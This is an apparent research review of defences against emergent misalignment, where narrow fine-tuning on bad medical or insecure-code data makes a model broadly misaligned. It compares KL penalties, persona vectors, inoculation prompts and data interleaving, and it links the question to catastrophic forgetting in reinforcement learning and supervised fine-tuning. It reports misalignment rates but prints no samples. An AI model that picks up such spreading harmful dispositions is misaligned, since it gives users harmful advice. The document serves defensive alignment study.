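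| Penalty strength | Medical data: general | Medical data: in domain | Security data: general | Security data: in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.8 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 16.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| β = 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| β = 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

A strong penalty stopped the model from learning either the narrow or the broad lesson, but a moderate one reduced general misalignment much more than narrow misalignment. With β at 0.03 on the medical data, general misalignment roughly halved while bad medical advice stayed as common as before. The penalty therefore seems to favor the narrow lesson, even though it was computed only on prompts from the training domain.

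Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Without a penalty, 32% of the answers to medical questions were incoherent and so couldn't count as misaligned, compared with 3.5% under a penalty of β = 0.1. Among coherent answers, the penalty lowered the misaligned share from 76% to 37% on medical questions and from 22% to 1.6% on general ones.

The cut-off at 30 also exaggerates the contrast, because the same shift in scores removes a larger fraction of a rare outcome than of a common one. If the scores followed bell curves of constant width, these changes would be shifts of about 1.0 standard deviation on medical questions and 1.4 on general ones. The penalty may therefore have weakened both lessons, the broad one only slightly more. Comparing these models with unpenalised ones, whose training was stopped early at the same rate of bad medical advice, would show whether even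 that difference is real.

### What the defence costs

To test whether the penalty blocks harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, a plus sign means multiply and a multiplication sign means add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30% and 38% of the problems in the three altered versions. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, it solved at most 1%. When the symbols kept their normal meanings, the model solved 48% with the penalty and 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

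The task is deliberately hard for a penalised model, since the reference model gives the required answers very little probability. The penalised model did better in a more realistic test, where the researchers trained it to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 44.6%, against 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Each score comes from a single run.

In a small reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, GRPO raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Adding a KL penalty lowered the final accuracy to 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1, so the strongest penalty left the model less accurate than before training.

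### Other defences

The study compared the penalty with several other methods. One adds an "evil" persona vector, a direction associated with malicious behaviour, to the model's internal state during training. Supplying the vector this way reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it. Inoculation prompting does something similar in words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. Interleaving mixes harmless examples into the training data. It worked best when the researchers chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and removed refusals.

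They also tried interleaving harmless prompts with answers written by the original model. This is closely related to a KL penalty on other domains. The average loss on such answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[-\log\pi(y\mid x)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big) + H\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $H$, the entropy of the reference model's answers, doesn't depend on the model being trained. Fitting the original model's answers therefore penalises drift from it on those prompts, with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. Sampling one answer per prompt makes this a noisier constraint than comparing all the next-token probabilities.

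| | Medical data: general | Medical data: in domain | Security data: general | Security data: in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 16.8 |
| KL penalty on the training data, β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Persona vector | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 17.9 | 14.7 |
| Selected harmless examples, 5% | 1.5 | 52.4 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| Original model's answers, 5% | 4.5 | 54.0 | 1.6 | 17.3 |
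| Original model's answers, 50% | 0.6 | 53.3 | 0.5 | 17.7 |

Training on the original model's answers to other prompts removed nearly all the general misalignment but none of the narrow misalignment. The on-task KL penalty did not come close to this result at any strength. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result and supports the idea that the choice of prompts matters more than whether a KL penalty is used.

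Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected harmless examples, which reduced general misalignment by 94% on average across the four datasets and did not harm the arithmetic task. The selection was less reliable in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On the medical data, 7.9% of that model's general answers were still misaligned with 5% of selected examples, compared with 2.5% with the KL penalty. The KL penalty also produced the fewest incoherent answers in most of the comparisons. The persona vector worked well in supervised training but failed in reinforcement learning, where accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak vector and fell to 38% with a strong one.

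### Staying close without a penalty

Emergent misalignment is one way a narrow lesson can have broad effects. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. The two may be connected, since a model that forgets its safety training could become misaligned. Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and a KL penalty seems like an obvious explanation.

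Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage with no penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. They compared the best performance on old tasks at each level of performance on the new one. With reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing some of them, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

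Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Each update makes answers the model already gives more or less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward text it would almost never write.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. The closest model that always succeeds is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 nats away. If supervised examples instead teach the model to always write one particular solution, which the reference model writes 0.1% of the time, the success rate is the same but the distance is 6.9 nats.

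Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest successful model. As β approaches zero, the penalised optimum converges to the same model. On-policy training can therefore break ties between correct answers much as a very weak KL penalty would. The proof assumes that the available models form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two is also available. This assumption is not generally true of neural networks.

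### Does distance explain forgetting?

To test whether distance was responsible, the researchers built a small task from images of handwritten digits. A network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind. They had also trained the network to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. Across both training methods, the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. The 96% figure uses the divergence averaged over the original model's answers. The version used in a KL penalty, which is averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers, explained 93%.

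They then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changed the distance while still using supervised training. In the language models, however, KL divergence explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting.

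Another comparison, on science questions, tested the effects of on-policy training and learning from mistakes separately. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which used both good and bad answers from outside sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, once with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and once without. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The table compares supervised fine-tuning with penalised GRPO for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

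| Trained on | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data are the main reason for reduced forgetting. Supervised training on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it to little or none.

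They found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their two smallest models, three tasks and three training methods. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, training on its own initial answers led to a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks. Training on a larger model's answers led to a greater divergence of 48 but a smaller loss of 28.9 points.

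Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a sharper exception in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger KL divergence. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads in the circuit the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks, so the result doesn't directly contradict a rule about divergence on the new task. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised model, which makes the effects of the two methods harder to separate.

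### The effect of the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from training settings that researchers chose only for performance on the new task.

On a tool-use task, they lowered the learning rate and batch size of supervised fine-tuning. The model scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on old ones. They also repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With gentler settings, supervised training matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model learned too little.

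On-policy training still had some advantages. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with a method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. They chose each method's settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. On science questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old ones, while the on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The on-policy method was clearly better on questions from the American bar exam, where it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

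These results show that avoiding forgetting doesn't require on-policy data, but they don't establish whether distance from the original model causes forgetting. A lower learning rate may work by keeping the model's outputs closer to the original's. The researchers measured how far the parameters moved, but this didn't distinguish the runs that forgot from those that didn't. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found parameter distance to be a poor guide. Testing the explanation would require comparing the runs' KL distances from the original model.

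Even if reinforcement learning finds the closest successful model, that model is closest only on the training task's prompts. The theorem doesn't limit how much the model's answers to other prompts change, so it is compatible with the emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. A model can keep its old abilities while a bad lesson spreads to other prompts, and preventing this may still require data from outside the task.
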